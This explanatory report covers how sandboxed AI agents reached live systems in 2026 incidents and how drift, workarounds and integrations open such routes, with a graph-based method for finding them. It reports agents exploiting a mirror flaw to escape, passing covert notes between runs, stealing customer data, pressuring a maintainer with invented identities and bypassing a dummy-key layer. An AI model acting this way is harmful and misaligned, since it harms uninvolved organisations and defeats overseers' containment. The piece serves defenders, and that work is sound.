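# Unplanned connections between sandboxed AI agents and live production systems

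## What separates an AI agent's sandbox from live systems

On 25 October 2026 an AI agent got into an internal sales application at WorkOS, an American company whose software handles logins for other developers' products. The agent copied customers' names, email addresses and phone numbers, and parts of sales and support conversations. A security researcher was running the agent through a cybersecurity benchmark, and WorkOS called its contact with the company "unintended", according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026). An employee noticed unusually heavy use of the system five days later. The bulk download was over by then, according to *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Origo. The researcher later came forward and said they had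 deleted the data.

An *agent* is a language model that works towards a goal in many steps by calling tools such as a shell (a text interface for giving a computer commands), a browser or an API (an interface through which one program uses another). A *sandbox* is a computing environment meant to limit what the code or agent inside it can reach. A *production system* is a live system that users, customers or organisations depend on, whoever owns it. A *route* is any chain of links by which an agent can read, change or trigger something in another system. An *unplanned connection* is a route that was not in the design approved by the people responsible. A *crossing* is an event in which an agent acts on a live system through an unplanned connection, or by using a permitted one beyond its purpose.

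By the autumn of 2026, four of the largest AI developers had acknowledged unplanned connections between their sandboxed agents and live systems. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* (2026) names OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. By 26 September, OpenAI alone had notified more than 100 organisations that its models might have bypassed security controls or otherwise affected their sites.

### The agent, its harness and its sandbox

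A language model by itself only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in a program called a harness. The harness sends the model a task and a list of tools, carries out any tool call in the model's reply, and sends back the result. The model then writes its next step, and the loop repeats until the task is finished or the budget runs out. The harness also determines how much of its environment the agent can access, as *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) points out.

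An "agent in a sandbox" may be a model running on one computer whose commands take effect on another. In Inspect, a testing framework from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), the harness sits outside the sandbox and sends commands into it, as AISI explains in *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*.

Four things confine an agent's commands. The most visible is the barrier between them and the host computer, which can be a container or a virtual machine. A container is an isolated group of processes that still uses the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a single kernel flaw exposes every container on the machine. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer with its own kernel, which isolates the commands more strongly. *Tracekit Box* (2026) uses a lightweight virtual machine that starts in a few hundred milliseconds, fast enough to give every job its own. Network rules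 determine which other machines the commands can contact, and identities (accounts, keys, tokens) determine what the commands can do on those machines. Storage determines which files the commands can access and what is kept from one run to the next.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) gives much the same list and adds that a sandbox works only if it mediates every relevant effect. A strong virtual machine with an open network connection doesn't meet that condition, which is a good reason to classify isolation separately for tools, host and network, as AISI does.

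If the network filter and the keys sit in the same virtual machine as the agent's commands, an agent that takes over that machine controls them too. In *Airlock*, Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) moved them into a separate virtual machine and measured the effect on performance. File access and small network messages slowed by less than 15 per cent. Bandwidth fell by half or more, which they say matters little for typical agent tasks.

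*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) formally defines a sandbox for testing as S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R). U is the system under test, E the model of the world around it and B the boundary. C is the set of inputs that experimenters can vary, M the monitoring, I the means of intervening and A the evidence that a run leaves behind. R is the residual risk, meaning whatever gets out across B despite the controls. This definition is broader than that of a cyber range, a contained network for practising attack and defence, which could serve as E. In these terms, an unplanned connection is a gap in B that nobody recorded under R.

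In the crossings of 2026, the live system mostly belonged to a third party that had not agreed to the test and did not know it was running. Engineers usually say "production" in contrast to their own test systems, so the natural concern is that an experiment will damage the company's own service. But a developer can fully wall off its own customer data and still leave other organisations' data within reach. CERT-In, India's cybersecurity agency, announced in October that models under test had entered Indian organisations' live systems and read confidential records. According to Reuters' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms' live systems, government says* (2026), none of those organisations had noticed, and they learned of it because the AI companies came forward.

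### Installing one package

Suppose a coding agent is repairing a program and needs a Python package that its sandbox lacks. The agent runs an install command, and the installer tries to contact PyPI, the public registry for Python software. That request is *egress*, which means network traffic leaving an environment. Blocking all egress makes a sandbox easy to reason about, but it also prevents the agent from downloading the package it needs for the repair.

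Operators can give a sandboxed agent limited outside access with an *allowlist*, a list of permitted destinations or actions that blocks everything else. Allowlisting by domain name is the common method, according to *Tracekit Box*. The list can be enforced by a *proxy*, a server that receives outgoing requests and forwards only those that match. If PyPI is on the list, the agent can install Python packages from it. But a domain name doesn't distinguish reading from writing, and a public registry accepts uploads as well as downloads.

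An alternative is to leave the public registry off the list and run a *package mirror*, an internal server that fetches and stores public packages so that sandboxes don't have to contact the internet. Each sandbox then needs access to only one internal address, but the mirror still has to contact the internet to fetch packages. The path from sandbox to mirror to registry is a *transitive route*, one that runs through at least one intermediate system that the agent is allowed to use. Finding out what a sandbox can reach requires following every such route to its end, which amounts to drawing a graph. If many sandboxes use the same mirror, it is also a *shared service*, a system that several environments use, and it may connect them to one another.

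The installer identifies itself to the mirror with a *credential*, which is a password, key or token that proves an identity and carries its permissions. Under *least privilege*, the rule that each identity gets only the permissions its task needs, this credential would only allow reading packages. An agent with a shell may well find a credential stored in its sandbox, and can then use it for everything it allows. Some designs therefore keep the real credential outside the sandbox. In *Tracekit Box*, the virtual machine holds a placeholder. A proxy on the host replaces the placeholder with the real credential only in requests to named destinations, and removes the credential from the responses.

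When a sandboxed agent installs even one package through a proxy and an internal mirror, the sandbox's isolation from the internet depends on the proxy's rules, the mirror's software and the permissions on a token. OpenAI's research environment followed this pattern before July 2026, according to the company's technical report on the Hugging Face incident. Agents worked in containers where they could use a shell and install packages. The network boundary was controlled separately, and many workloads shared one credential for the internal mirror.

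Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told CNN that this sandbox was not completely cut off. Ji thinks more aggressive sandboxing might mean flying engineers to a data centre to plug into the network there, Gold reports in *What went wrong*. That would suit some tests, but AISI notes in *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* that many others need outside services because they measure how an agent behaves while browsing the web or using third-party tools.

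### Open by mistake, broken through, or used beyond its purpose

An agent can come into contact with a live system in three situations, and each requires different work from whoever is responsible for keeping the two separate.

A sandbox can be connected to live systems by mistake, when its running configuration includes a link that the approved design does not. Only this situation is an unplanned connection in the strict sense, and the agent needs no special skill to use the link. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes incidents in which Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it on. Google and Meta also traced their incidents to misconfigured test environments, according to Tom's Guide. The mistake may be present from the start or develop through *drift*, the gradual departure of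 a running system from its approved design.

Agents can also reach live systems by exploiting a permitted connection. OpenAI had approved the path from its sandboxes to the mirror, and in July 2026 its agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in the mirror's software to reach the internet and then Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Like an open gateway, the flaw was a route that the design didn't include, but finding it requires a different check. Comparing the configuration with the design will reveal an open gateway, but not a flaw unknown even to the software's maker in a correctly configured mirror.

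Sometimes an agent uses the access it has for something its operators never intended. In July 2026 AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times with internet access enabled so that agents could download tools. In 10 of those runs, an agent used that access against real people and organisations. One tried to place malicious code in an open-source project and invented identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) stresses that no model escaped its sandbox, which is architecturally correct, since the virtual machines held and no agent tried to break out of them. But AISI had approved internet access only for downloading tools, and no technical control enforced that limit.

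An account of these connections should include both broken links and misused permissions, because a team that looked only for mistakes would have concluded that OpenAI's mirror and AISI's internet access were set up as planned. The organisation whose systems the agent reaches has an intruder however the agent got in.

It is not always possible to tell whether an agent got out through an exploited flaw or an open gateway. In its *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), WorkOS attributed the October access to an agent that "escaped its testing environment", which could describe either. When Origo reported the case, nobody had published how the agent got out. It is clearer how the agent got into WorkOS, which was through an unplanned connection on the company's side. An old WorkOS application, built for internal use, was reachable from the internet and accepted an easily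 guessed development identifier.

### Tests without safeguards, and agents that keep looking

Agents under test often run without protections that the public versions have. A released model usually comes with monitoring, a system prompt containing the developer's standing instructions, and classifiers, which are separate filters that detect and block dangerous activity. Testers switch the classifiers off to measure what the model itself can do. If a classifier blocked the first step of an attack, a model that could break into a server would get the same score as one that couldn't. Developers want to know the model's actual abilities before release so that they can decide which safeguards it needs. Anthropic's models still had their safety training in the tests that went wrong.

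This leaves containment as the main safeguard. In experiments after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that a model's propensity to compromise infrastructure during the same evaluation could fall more than a hundredfold with the production harness and system prompt in place. These figures are preliminary, cover one evaluation, and come from the company whose agents did the damage. Even if the real effect were a tenth of that, a test run would need a much stronger boundary than a customer's session with the same model. It is easy to assume the reverse because a test range with only fictional targets looks low-risk, as Anthropic concedes.

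Some safeguards could also stay on without affecting the results. A monitor can watch a run and alert a person without changing the score, but Anthropic ran its tests without the usual monitoring or the classifiers.

An overlooked route out of the sandbox is more dangerous when an agent is persistent. An ordinary installer prints an error and stops when a request is refused, but an agent can read the error and try something else. A *capture-the-flag exercise*, a security test in which the player must break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of text, requires the agent to keep trying other approaches.

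The best evidence on why agents probe their sandboxes comes from OpenAI. Of the 898 tasks in the evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident, 198 (22 per cent) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised inside the mirror. Models were more likely to probe their sandbox when they could work for longer. Training had strengthened the habit, because models earned reward when probing led to a finished task. AISI also suspects that near-impossible tasks play a part, because it found that a faulty prompt in some runs made its challenge look unsolvable within the rules. But some of its agents strayed even when they had the instructions they needed, so impossible tasks can be only part of the explanation.

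AISI also put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, into a sandbox with no outside network access except through internal proxies, and prompted it to find out where it was. The agent worked out AISI's name and an employee's full name, and a single request gave it more than a thousand names of models that AISI had fine-tuned. When the team added a layer that showed it only dummy keys and addresses, the agent bypassed it. Most agents are not instructed to search as OpenClaw was, so the experiment shows what a search can find but is weak evidence of how often agents start one.

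The more often agents are run, the more likely one is to find a gap in the sandbox. If a gap has a one in 10,000 chance of being found in any single run, the chance that at least one of *n* independent runs finds it is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ. That is about 10 per cent after 1,000 runs and a near certainty after 100,000. If runs can leave notes for one another, as OpenAI's could, only one of them needs to find the gap. Developers work at this scale. Anthropic's review covered 141,006 runs, of which six, or about one in 23,500, reached real organisations. Someone who read a few hundred of those transcripts at random would almost certainly have missed all six.

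## How separated systems become joined over time

A sandbox can be closed when its owners approve it and open six months later without anyone deciding to open it. In its report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI names human error as one common source of accidental security gaps. Others come from "the combination of several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks", or from engineers who change a system without realising that it matters for security. OpenAI gives no examples and doesn't say how often each occurs. Its own agents got out in July through flaws in the mirror's software. This is a general lesson from a company that runs such systems, and most of the detailed evidence for it is older than AI agents.

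Ordinary work can join separate systems through maintenance that keeps a system running, workarounds that save people time, and integrations that connect systems so they can work together.

### Maintenance

Suppose an update fails inside a sandbox because the installer can't contact the supplier's server. An engineer adds a temporary rule to the *firewall*, the device or program that decides which traffic may pass between networks, and intends to delete it that evening. The update works, but the engineer moves on without deleting the rule. Because the leftover rule doesn't cause a fault, as a missing rule would, nothing prompts anyone to remove it. A year later, a new engineer finds the rule, which does no visible harm, and can't tell whether deleting it would break a job that still depends on it.

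A remote-support link tends to last even longer, because the supplier needs it again for the next repair. It also extends the network to computers that the owner doesn't manage. A firewall filters only the traffic that passes through it, so a supplier's line that ends behind the firewall effectively puts the supplier's network inside the owner's.

Rebuilding a server can reopen an old route. Engineers usually rebuild from a saved configuration, so if someone has since closed a route on the running server but not in the saved file, the rebuild reopens it. A rebuild can also leave unknown faults in place, as when OpenAI rebuilt its package mirror on 6 July 2026 and agents regained internet access within two days.

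Upgrades also carry old settings forward, as the computer scientist Avishai Wool found in *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors* (2004). He examined 37 sets of rules for Check Point's FireWall-1 firewall, from companies and other organisations. Version 4.1 came with safer defaults and a set-up wizard, which together could have prevented five of the 12 kinds of error he counted, but the average number of errors fell only from 9.63 to 7.17. Wool thought this was probably because the improvements helped only people who wrote a new rule set. An upgrade converted an existing rule set with all its insecure permissions intact.

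### The contractor's line at Davis-Besse

On 25 January 2003 the Slammer worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, got into the network of the Davis-Besse nuclear power plant in Ohio through a contractor's link. Slammer spread through a flaw in Microsoft's database software by sending small packets to random addresses. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2003) described the worm's path in a notice to other plants, *Potential Vulnerability of Plant Computer Network to Worm Infection*.

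The plant's network was linked to the corporate network of its operator, FirstEnergy Nuclear. A firewall between the corporate network and the outside blocked the port that the Slammer worm used. But a consultant who supplied an application to the company had a T1 line, a dedicated high-speed connection, that connected to the corporate network behind the firewall. Slammer infected a server at the consultant's firm, then travelled along the line to the corporate network and from there to the plant.

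The worm's traffic overloaded the site network until the computers could no longer communicate. By 4:50 p.m. the display that gives operators the plant's main safety readings was down, and it stayed down for 4 hours and 50 minutes. The plant's process computer failed soon afterwards and was down for just over six hours. The NRC didn't consider the event significant, because the systems that control and protect the reactor kept working. The plant had also been offline since February 2002, and the display had an analogue backup that the worm didn't affect, according to OODA Loop (2003), a news site that summarised reporting by SecurityFocus.

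OODA Loop reports that staff believed the firewall protected the plant, and the firewall did block Slammer on every connection that passed through it. In a February 2002 security order, the NRC had warned the operator about external connections that bypass a network's protections. The company's IT staff dealt with the order but didn't tell the engineers who looked after the plant's computers. Those engineers also hadn't heard of the patch that Microsoft had released for the database flaw six months before the worm arrived.

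Afterwards the operator required its network staff to document every external connection, and it put a firewall between the corporate and plant networks. Chris Wysopal, a security specialist quoted by CBS News, said the plant hadn't violated the NRC's cybersecurity guidelines and concluded that the guidelines must be wrong. If he was right that the plant complied, it could have passed an audit against those guidelines with the contractor's line in place.

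Davis-Besse is a single case, and it came to light because something failed. OODA Loop mentions an expert's concern that connections between plant and corporate networks were becoming more common in the nuclear industry, but we can't tell from that how many supposedly isolated plants had such a link. The case does show that getting in through such a link takes little skill, since Slammer contained no information about the plant and picked its addresses at random.

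### Workarounds

People usually create workarounds when a control slows them down. In one hypothetical case, a research group needs a separate credential for each type of job, and another team takes two days to issue one. The group instead puts a single credential with broad permissions into its standard job template. Other groups copy the template because it works. Within months the credential has the combined permissions of every job that uses it, and no one can tell from the logs which group did what. Revoking it would stop the work of people the original group has never met.

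OpenAI's shared credential for its package mirror was part of the design, but it had an effect similar to that of a workaround. It let all the agents write files to the mirror, so they could set up their message board there without exploiting a software flaw.

People may have good reasons for taking such shortcuts. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997) argued that workers practically never follow rules and instructions to the letter. Whoever writes an instruction has one task in mind, but the worker has several to do at once. He pointed out that civil servants can go on strike by following every rule. Even nuclear plant operators regularly modify their instructions, and Rasmussen considered many of these violations rational given the operators' workload and the time available.

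Managers can also create a hazard when they approve an exception to a rule and the people who rely on that rule don't hear about it. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The written order required fighters to sweep the no-fly zone before any other allied aircraft entered it. The helicopters travelled so often to Zakhu, a town inside the zone, that they had an official exception. Leveson, Allen and Storey explain in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* that nobody had told the fighter pilots about this exception. The pilots had heard repeatedly that no friendly helicopters were in the area.

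An unplanned connection can form if the network team opens a sandbox port for one group while the team that runs cybersecurity tests still relies on the written rule that all ports are closed. Both teams can produce a document that supports their view of which ports are open.

### Integrations

Two systems can each pass review and still form a route from a sandbox to production once somebody connects them. Suppose a company wants to let a sandbox write to a log store. A reviewer finds that the log store has no outgoing connections and approves. Four months later, another team asks to install a maintenance tool that reads the log store and restarts live services when certain entries appear. The team doesn't know about the sandbox, so it doesn't mention it in the request. A different reviewer agrees that the tool should be able to restart services. Although both reviewers answered their own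 question correctly, an agent in the sandbox can now trigger a restart in production by writing one of those entries.

The number of possible connections grows faster than the number of systems. With *n* systems there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so four systems have six pairs and 13 have 78. Wool included this quantity in his measure of how complex a firewall is, where *n* is the number of network connections on the firewall, which was at most 13 in his sample.

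Adding a network to a firewall can also change what an existing rule permits without changing its text, so comparing the rule with an earlier version would not reveal the change. Administrators often let internal users connect to "any" destination, meaning any website. The rule works as intended on a firewall that connects only two networks. More than 86 per cent of the firewalls in Wool's study connected at least three, typically because the organisation kept its public servers on a separate network. On these firewalls, the same rule also gives internal users free access to the public servers, and often gives those servers free access to the internal network.

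In the spring of 2026, OpenAI intended some workloads in its research environment to run without internet access and let others read the web through a central cache. An agent without internet access could, in principle, receive a file through the shared mirror from an agent that had access. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file for its task reasoned that an agent in another environment might have it, and left a note in the mirror asking for an upload.

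### Errors in real firewalls

Wool's two studies are unusual because organisations rarely let outsiders see their firewall rules. In the 2004 study of 37 rule sets, nine of the 12 errors appeared in more than half of the sets. Almost 80 per cent let any type of service in from outside and also allowed insecure access to the firewall. Only one rule set had just a single error.

Wool measured the complexity of a rule set (*RC*) by adding the number of rules, the number of named groups of addresses and other network objects, and the number of pairs of network connections. The expected number of errors was roughly ln(*RC*) + 1.5. This formula gives about five errors for the simplest rule set, which had an *RC* of 30, and between 10 and 11 for the most complex, which had an *RC* of 8,521. All the rule sets with three errors or fewer had an *RC* below 100.

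Organisations that bought the most expensive firewall hardware had, if anything, more errors than the rest, though Wool had expected them to have better administrators and fewer errors. He suspects that their firewalls had been in service longer and had been managed by more people, which is the closest his data come to showing that errors accumulate with age.

Wool (2010), in *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors*, repeated the study on 84 rule sets, collected between 2003 and 2005 from two manufacturers' firewalls, and checked them against a new list of 36 errors. More than 60 per cent of the firewalls had a rule that allowed any service to any destination. Forty-two per cent let in Microsoft networking services that many internet worms had used to spread. More complex rule sets again tended to have more errors, but this time newer software versions did not have fewer errors than older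 ones.

These figures probably overstate how bad the average firewall was. The organisations had paid to have their rules audited, or had bought software to do it, and Wool acknowledges that such customers may have unusually complex or badly configured firewalls. He also co-founded the company that sold the software. But he counted only breaches of widely accepted guidelines, so he would have missed a route that broke only the organisation's own policy.

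Complexity and errors are linked partly because larger rule sets have more places for an error to occur. Wool recorded whether each type of error occurred at least once, which is more likely in a set of 2,000 rules than in a set of 20, even if the administrators are equally careful. He also examined each firewall at only one point in time. Observing drift directly would require measuring the same firewalls repeatedly over several years.

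### Why nobody decides on the result

Accident researchers have several explanations for how competent people can arrive at a dangerous arrangement that none of them chose. Rasmussen describes work as movement inside a space with three boundaries, which mark where the organisation goes bankrupt, where the workload becomes unbearable and where the work becomes unsafe. Managers push for lower costs and workers look for ways to save effort, so everyday practice moves away from the first two boundaries and towards the third.

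This migration is hard to notice in a system with several layers of defence, because violating one layer has no immediate effect. How far one person can safely relax a defence also depends on which defences other people have already weakened. One team may accept a loose network rule because the virtual machine is strong, while another accepts a weaker virtual machine because the network is supposed to be closed. Rasmussen therefore expects defences to decay systematically wherever cost pressure dominates. In his analysis of the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, the people responsible for cargo, passengers, schedules and harbour design each tried to work efficiently in their own department, and none could see how their decisions combined.

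The sociologist Diane Vaughan gives more weight to how people interpret warnings. She studied NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off in January 1986 when rubber seals in a booster failed. A presidential commission concluded that managers had broken NASA's rules. Vaughan recounts in *Theorizing disaster* (2004) that she initially agreed, but then examined the three most controversial apparent violations and found that all three actions complied with the rules.

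Vaughan called the process she found "the normalisation of deviance". Engineers had seen damage to the seals on earlier flights. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, they investigated it each time and made repairs that seemed to work, and because the shuttle kept returning, NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk. Each review started from the damage already accepted, so the standard shifted without anyone noticing. The same process in a sandbox would probably produce a series of alerts about odd traffic, each with a sensible note explaining why it was harmless.

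In *Friendly Fire*, Scott Snook uses the Black Hawk shootdown to develop the idea of *practical drift*, the slow separation of practice from written procedure. Each unit adapts the rules to its own work. This does little harm while the units work apart, but it becomes dangerous when one unit has to rely on another to follow the original procedure. Snook concluded that everyone involved had behaved as one would expect, and he called the shootdown a "normal accident".

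The term "normal accident" comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow's 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. Perrow argued that some systems have so many hidden interactions that their designers can't foresee them all. If the parts are also tightly coupled, so that trouble in one spreads quickly to the next, he argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually. In his theory, this can happen even when everyone follows procedure, so it applies to new systems as well as old ones.

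The shootdown involved an interaction of this kind. The Black Hawk helicopters lacked the fighters' anti-jamming radios, so they stayed on a different frequency, which staff had presented to the commander as a safety measure. The fighters had orders to switch off the anti-jamming mode when talking to certain aircraft that lacked these radios, but Black Hawks weren't on the list. Each arrangement was meant to help, but together they left the helicopter and fighter crews unable to speak to each other. Leveson and colleagues note that all the equipment worked as intended, except perhaps the electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft.

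For somebody responsible for a sandbox, the theories differ most in the checks they imply. Comparing the running configuration with the approved design would reveal practical drift, but it would miss a Perrow-style interaction, because every part may match its design. It would also miss a normalised risk that somebody has written into the design. Finding that risk requires comparing the current design with the original. Rasmussen's theory suggests looking where deadlines are tightest. He preferred to make the boundary of safe operation visible to the people working near it, and expected wider safety margins to help less because people adapt and use up the extra room.

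### The problem of hindsight

The main objection to these theories is that they explain accidents only after they have happened, when an investigator knows which of many decisions mattered and can trace a path back through them. Official inquiries identified more than 130 mistakes in the Black Hawk shootdown, enough to support several explanations. Leveson and colleagues observe that Snook, a US government audit office and the mother of one of the dead officers each explained it differently, in some respects significantly so. One could also describe the contractor's line at Davis-Besse as either practical drift or an unexpected interaction, and the NRC's notice doesn't mention the cost or time pressure that would favour Rasmussen's account.

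Most organisations that drift never have a disaster. If nearly every company takes shortcuts under pressure, finding shortcuts at a company that had an accident doesn't show that the shortcuts caused it. A convincing test would need to compare similar organisations that drifted by different amounts.

Evidence can still count against the theories to some extent, though. Vaughan gave up her original explanation, deliberate misconduct, in the thirteenth month of her project because NASA's documents contradicted it. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* offers weaker support. It simulates an organisation under pressure to improve performance and reproduces the drift that Rasmussen described. This shows that his account is coherent, but the support is weaker because a model built from a theory can be expected to behave as the theory predicts.

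The theories are more useful for deciding where to look than for predicting when a separation will fail. Rasmussen thought that removing the immediate cause of an accident achieves little, because another cause would probably have set it off later. Someone who closes an unplanned connection should also look for the pressure that produced it, since the same pressure may already have produced others.

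### How small risks accumulate

Rare mistakes can add up quickly. Suppose engineers make 40 changes a week to a sandbox and the systems around it, and each change has a 0.1 per cent chance of opening a route to a live system (both numbers are invented). A reviewer who called any one change safe would be right 99.9 per cent of the time. But in 26 weeks there are 1,040 changes, and if they are independent, the chance that at least one opens a route is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁴⁰, or about 65 per cent.

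The assumption of independence leaves out several things, most importantly that changes can combine, as OpenAI warns. Suppose no single change can open a route, but any two changes have a one-in-a-million chance of opening one together. A reviewer who assesses each change alone would now be right every time. But the 1,040 changes made in 26 weeks form 540,280 pairs, and the chance that at least one pair opens a route is about 42 per cent, if the pairs are treated as roughly independent. The number of pairs roughly quadruples when the period doubles, so this risk starts low but catches up with the risk from single changes.

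| Period | Changes | Chance of a route if one change is enough | Chance of a route if two changes must combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 weeks | 520 | 41% | 13% |
| 26 weeks | 1,040 | 65% | 42% |
| 52 weeks | 2,080 | 88% | 88% |

The 40 changes in a week may also all be copies of one template, in which case they are either all safe or all faulty. The chance that at least one route opens in 26 weeks then drops to 2.6 per cent, but a faulty template opens 40 routes at once, so the average number of routes stays the same. A team could go years without a problem through luck and wrongly credit its engineering.

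The risk per change is also unlikely to stay at 0.1 per cent. Wool's results suggest that it may rise as the configuration becomes more complex, and Rasmussen's suggest that it may rise as deadlines approach. Rasmussen argued that before disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl, the same competitive pressure had weakened several defences together. He rejected the idea that these disasters came from a coincidence of independent failures.

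Finally, the calculation doesn't include how long each route stays open. At the invented rates, a single change opens a route once every 25 weeks on average. If each route stays open for ten weeks before someone finds and closes it, the chance that at least one is open at any moment is about 33 per cent. If someone closes each route within a week, the chance is at most about 4 per cent.

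## Listing every route from a sandbox to live systems

Whoever is responsible for a sandbox starts by listing its routes to live systems, because they can't close a route they don't know about. A convenient form for the list is a *directed graph*, a set of points (nodes) joined by one-way arrows (edges). The nodes are containers, servers, databases, accounts, keys and outside organisations. An edge from A to B means that A can make B act, or can change what B reads or runs.

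In these terms, the requirement is that no chain of edges leads from any sandbox node to any production node. An unplanned connection appears as an edge that exists in fact, is missing from the graph that the owners approved, and completes such a chain. Building the inventory takes five steps:

1. Mark the sandbox nodes and the production nodes, and count the internet among the latter.
2. From each sandbox node, draw an edge to everything that it can make act or whose inputs it can change.
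3. Do the same for every node that the last round added, until a round adds nothing new.
4. Work backwards from the production nodes, asking what can make each one act or change its inputs.
5. Compare the edges with the approved design. Remove those that complete a route, or find someone who will answer for leaving them in place.

The sandbox's team can usually do the forward search, while the teams that run the live systems are better placed to do the backward one. If the two lists share even one node, there is a route, though perhaps neither team knows all of it.

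### Why a firewall diagram is not enough

Many organisations already have a diagram of their firewalls, but it can't serve as the graph unchanged, because its arrows only show which machine may open a connection to which other machine. When a server downloads a program, the server opens the connection and the program travels the other way. Anyone who can alter the program at its source can change what the server runs next, so the edge in the graph should point from the source to the server, opposite to the arrow on the diagram.

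*MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) describes a simulated attack that used such an edge. MulVAL is a program that works out how far an intruder could get through a network. In the simulated network, employees' workstations ran programs from a shared file server, so that administrators had only one copy to update. An intruder took over the public web server, moved on to the file server and altered the programs there. When an employee next ran one of them, the intruder gained control of that employee's workstation without ever having opened a connection to it.

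### A route through six nodes

Suppose a map of a company's systems has six nodes: the internet, an agent container, a package mirror, a build server, a deployment key and the production database. The build server assembles new versions of the company's product and holds the deployment key, a credential for installing those versions that also gives access to the production database. Different teams approved the five links between these nodes, each for a good reason.

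| Link | Reason for the link | Who opens the connection | Direction of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container and mirror | Agents need packages | Container | Container → mirror |
| Mirror and internet | The mirror needs new packages | Mirror | Both ways |
| Mirror and build server | Builds need the same packages | Build server | Mirror → build server |
| Build server and key | Releases should run without a person | Nobody, because the key is a file on the server | Build server → key |
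| Key and database | Some releases change the database's structure | Build server | Key → database |

On the firewall diagram, the arrows from the container lead to the mirror and then to the internet. They don't reach the build server, because its arrow points towards the mirror. The graph of influence has a route from the container to the mirror, the build server, the key and finally the database, because an agent that can change a package in the mirror can influence what the build server runs, and the build server has the key.

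The sandbox's approved design contains only the first two links. The build team added the third later, through a request about builds that didn't mention agents. That link is the unplanned connection, even though somebody approved it. Removing any one of the four links between the container and the database would break this route, and the third is probably the easiest to remove, since the build team could run its own mirror.

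A mirror that fetches packages on request also stores them, so a request to read can change what the mirror contains. After OpenAI removed its agents' shared credential for the mirror in early July 2026, agents kept leaving each other notes there in folder names. Even if the sandbox team says that agents only read from the mirror, it is safer to draw the first edge until somebody has tested that it doesn't exist.

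Drawing edges this freely produces false alarms. Any sandbox with a package mirror has a route to the internet on paper, and in a large enough graph almost everything would seem able to influence almost everything else. Labeling each edge with what can pass along it makes the graph more useful. For example, the edge from mirror to internet might be labeled "downloads from three registries". A chain then matters only if what arrives at each node is enough to trigger the next link.

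Programs that map possible attacks formalize the same idea. *Attack Graph Generation on HPC Clusters* (2025) describes each vulnerability by its preconditions, which must hold before an attacker can exploit it, and its postconditions, which hold afterwards. An attack continues when the postconditions of one step satisfy the preconditions of another.

Labels can be wrong, though. "Fetches packages" would have described what OpenAI's mirror was designed to do, but not what its flawed software allowed. If an owner decides that an edge is harmless because of its label, the inventory should still include the edge, along with the restriction that the decision depends on.

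### One service, a thousand routes

Suppose 40 sandboxes can reach a service that can reach 25 systems. Those 65 links create up to 40 × 25 = 1,000 two-step routes. When a team asks to connect a 26th system to the service, the reviewer sees only one new link, but that link can create as many as 40 more routes.

The service can also connect the sandboxes to one another. If each of the 40 sandboxes can write to it and read from it, there are 40 × 39 = 1,560 one-way routes between them. OpenAI's agents used routes like these for their message board.

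These are upper limits, because some services pass on very little of what they receive. A server that only reports the time could have the same 65 links as a mirror and be much less useful to an agent. The limit is still the right starting figure when the agents can look for flaws, because an agent that takes over a service can reach everything the service can. GitLab, which sells software-development tools, draws this conclusion about allowlists in *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026). It advises treating an internal service as if it were exposed to the internet whenever untrusted code can reach it.

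Shared services are also a good place to intervene, because all 1,000 routes run through one node. Restricting what that node can contact limits how far every route can reach. GitLab recommends limiting a mirror's outgoing connections to the registries it serves.

### Where to look for each kind of route

No single record lists all the connections. Direct network links appear in firewall rules, routing tables and cloud network settings. Teams often check the rules for IPv4, the older system of internet addresses, and forget that IPv6 needs its own. Private links between two cloud networks are also easy to overlook. The running settings matter more than the plan because the two can differ. Anthropic found that internet access was on in tests that were supposed to have none.

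The best place to start looking for shared services is the configuration inside the sandbox, which names the servers that supply packages, collect logs, look up addresses and check logins. Inventories tend to list what each service is for but not what else its software can do, such as make outside requests, as OpenAI's mirror did for agents.

Credentials turn up in configuration files, job templates, container images and the settings a program receives when it starts. After finding one, the operator also has to check its permissions in the system that issued it, because they may go well beyond the current task. An inventory also can't list credentials that the operator never issued. On 10 July 2026, one of OpenAI's agents found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset. An agent with internet access may be able to use any password or key left in public, so the graph should keep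 the edge from the internet to other people's systems even when the sandbox contains no keys.

Some routes run through stored data or software, so there is no live connection between the sandbox and production to find. For example, a sandbox might write a file on Monday that a production job reads on Thursday, and each connection looks harmless by itself. To find these routes, it helps to list every place the sandbox can write and identify who or what reads from it. The readers may include engineers who copy an agent's code into their own work. In July, agents replaced a trusted container image in the mirror's cache with one of their own, though OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload ran it.

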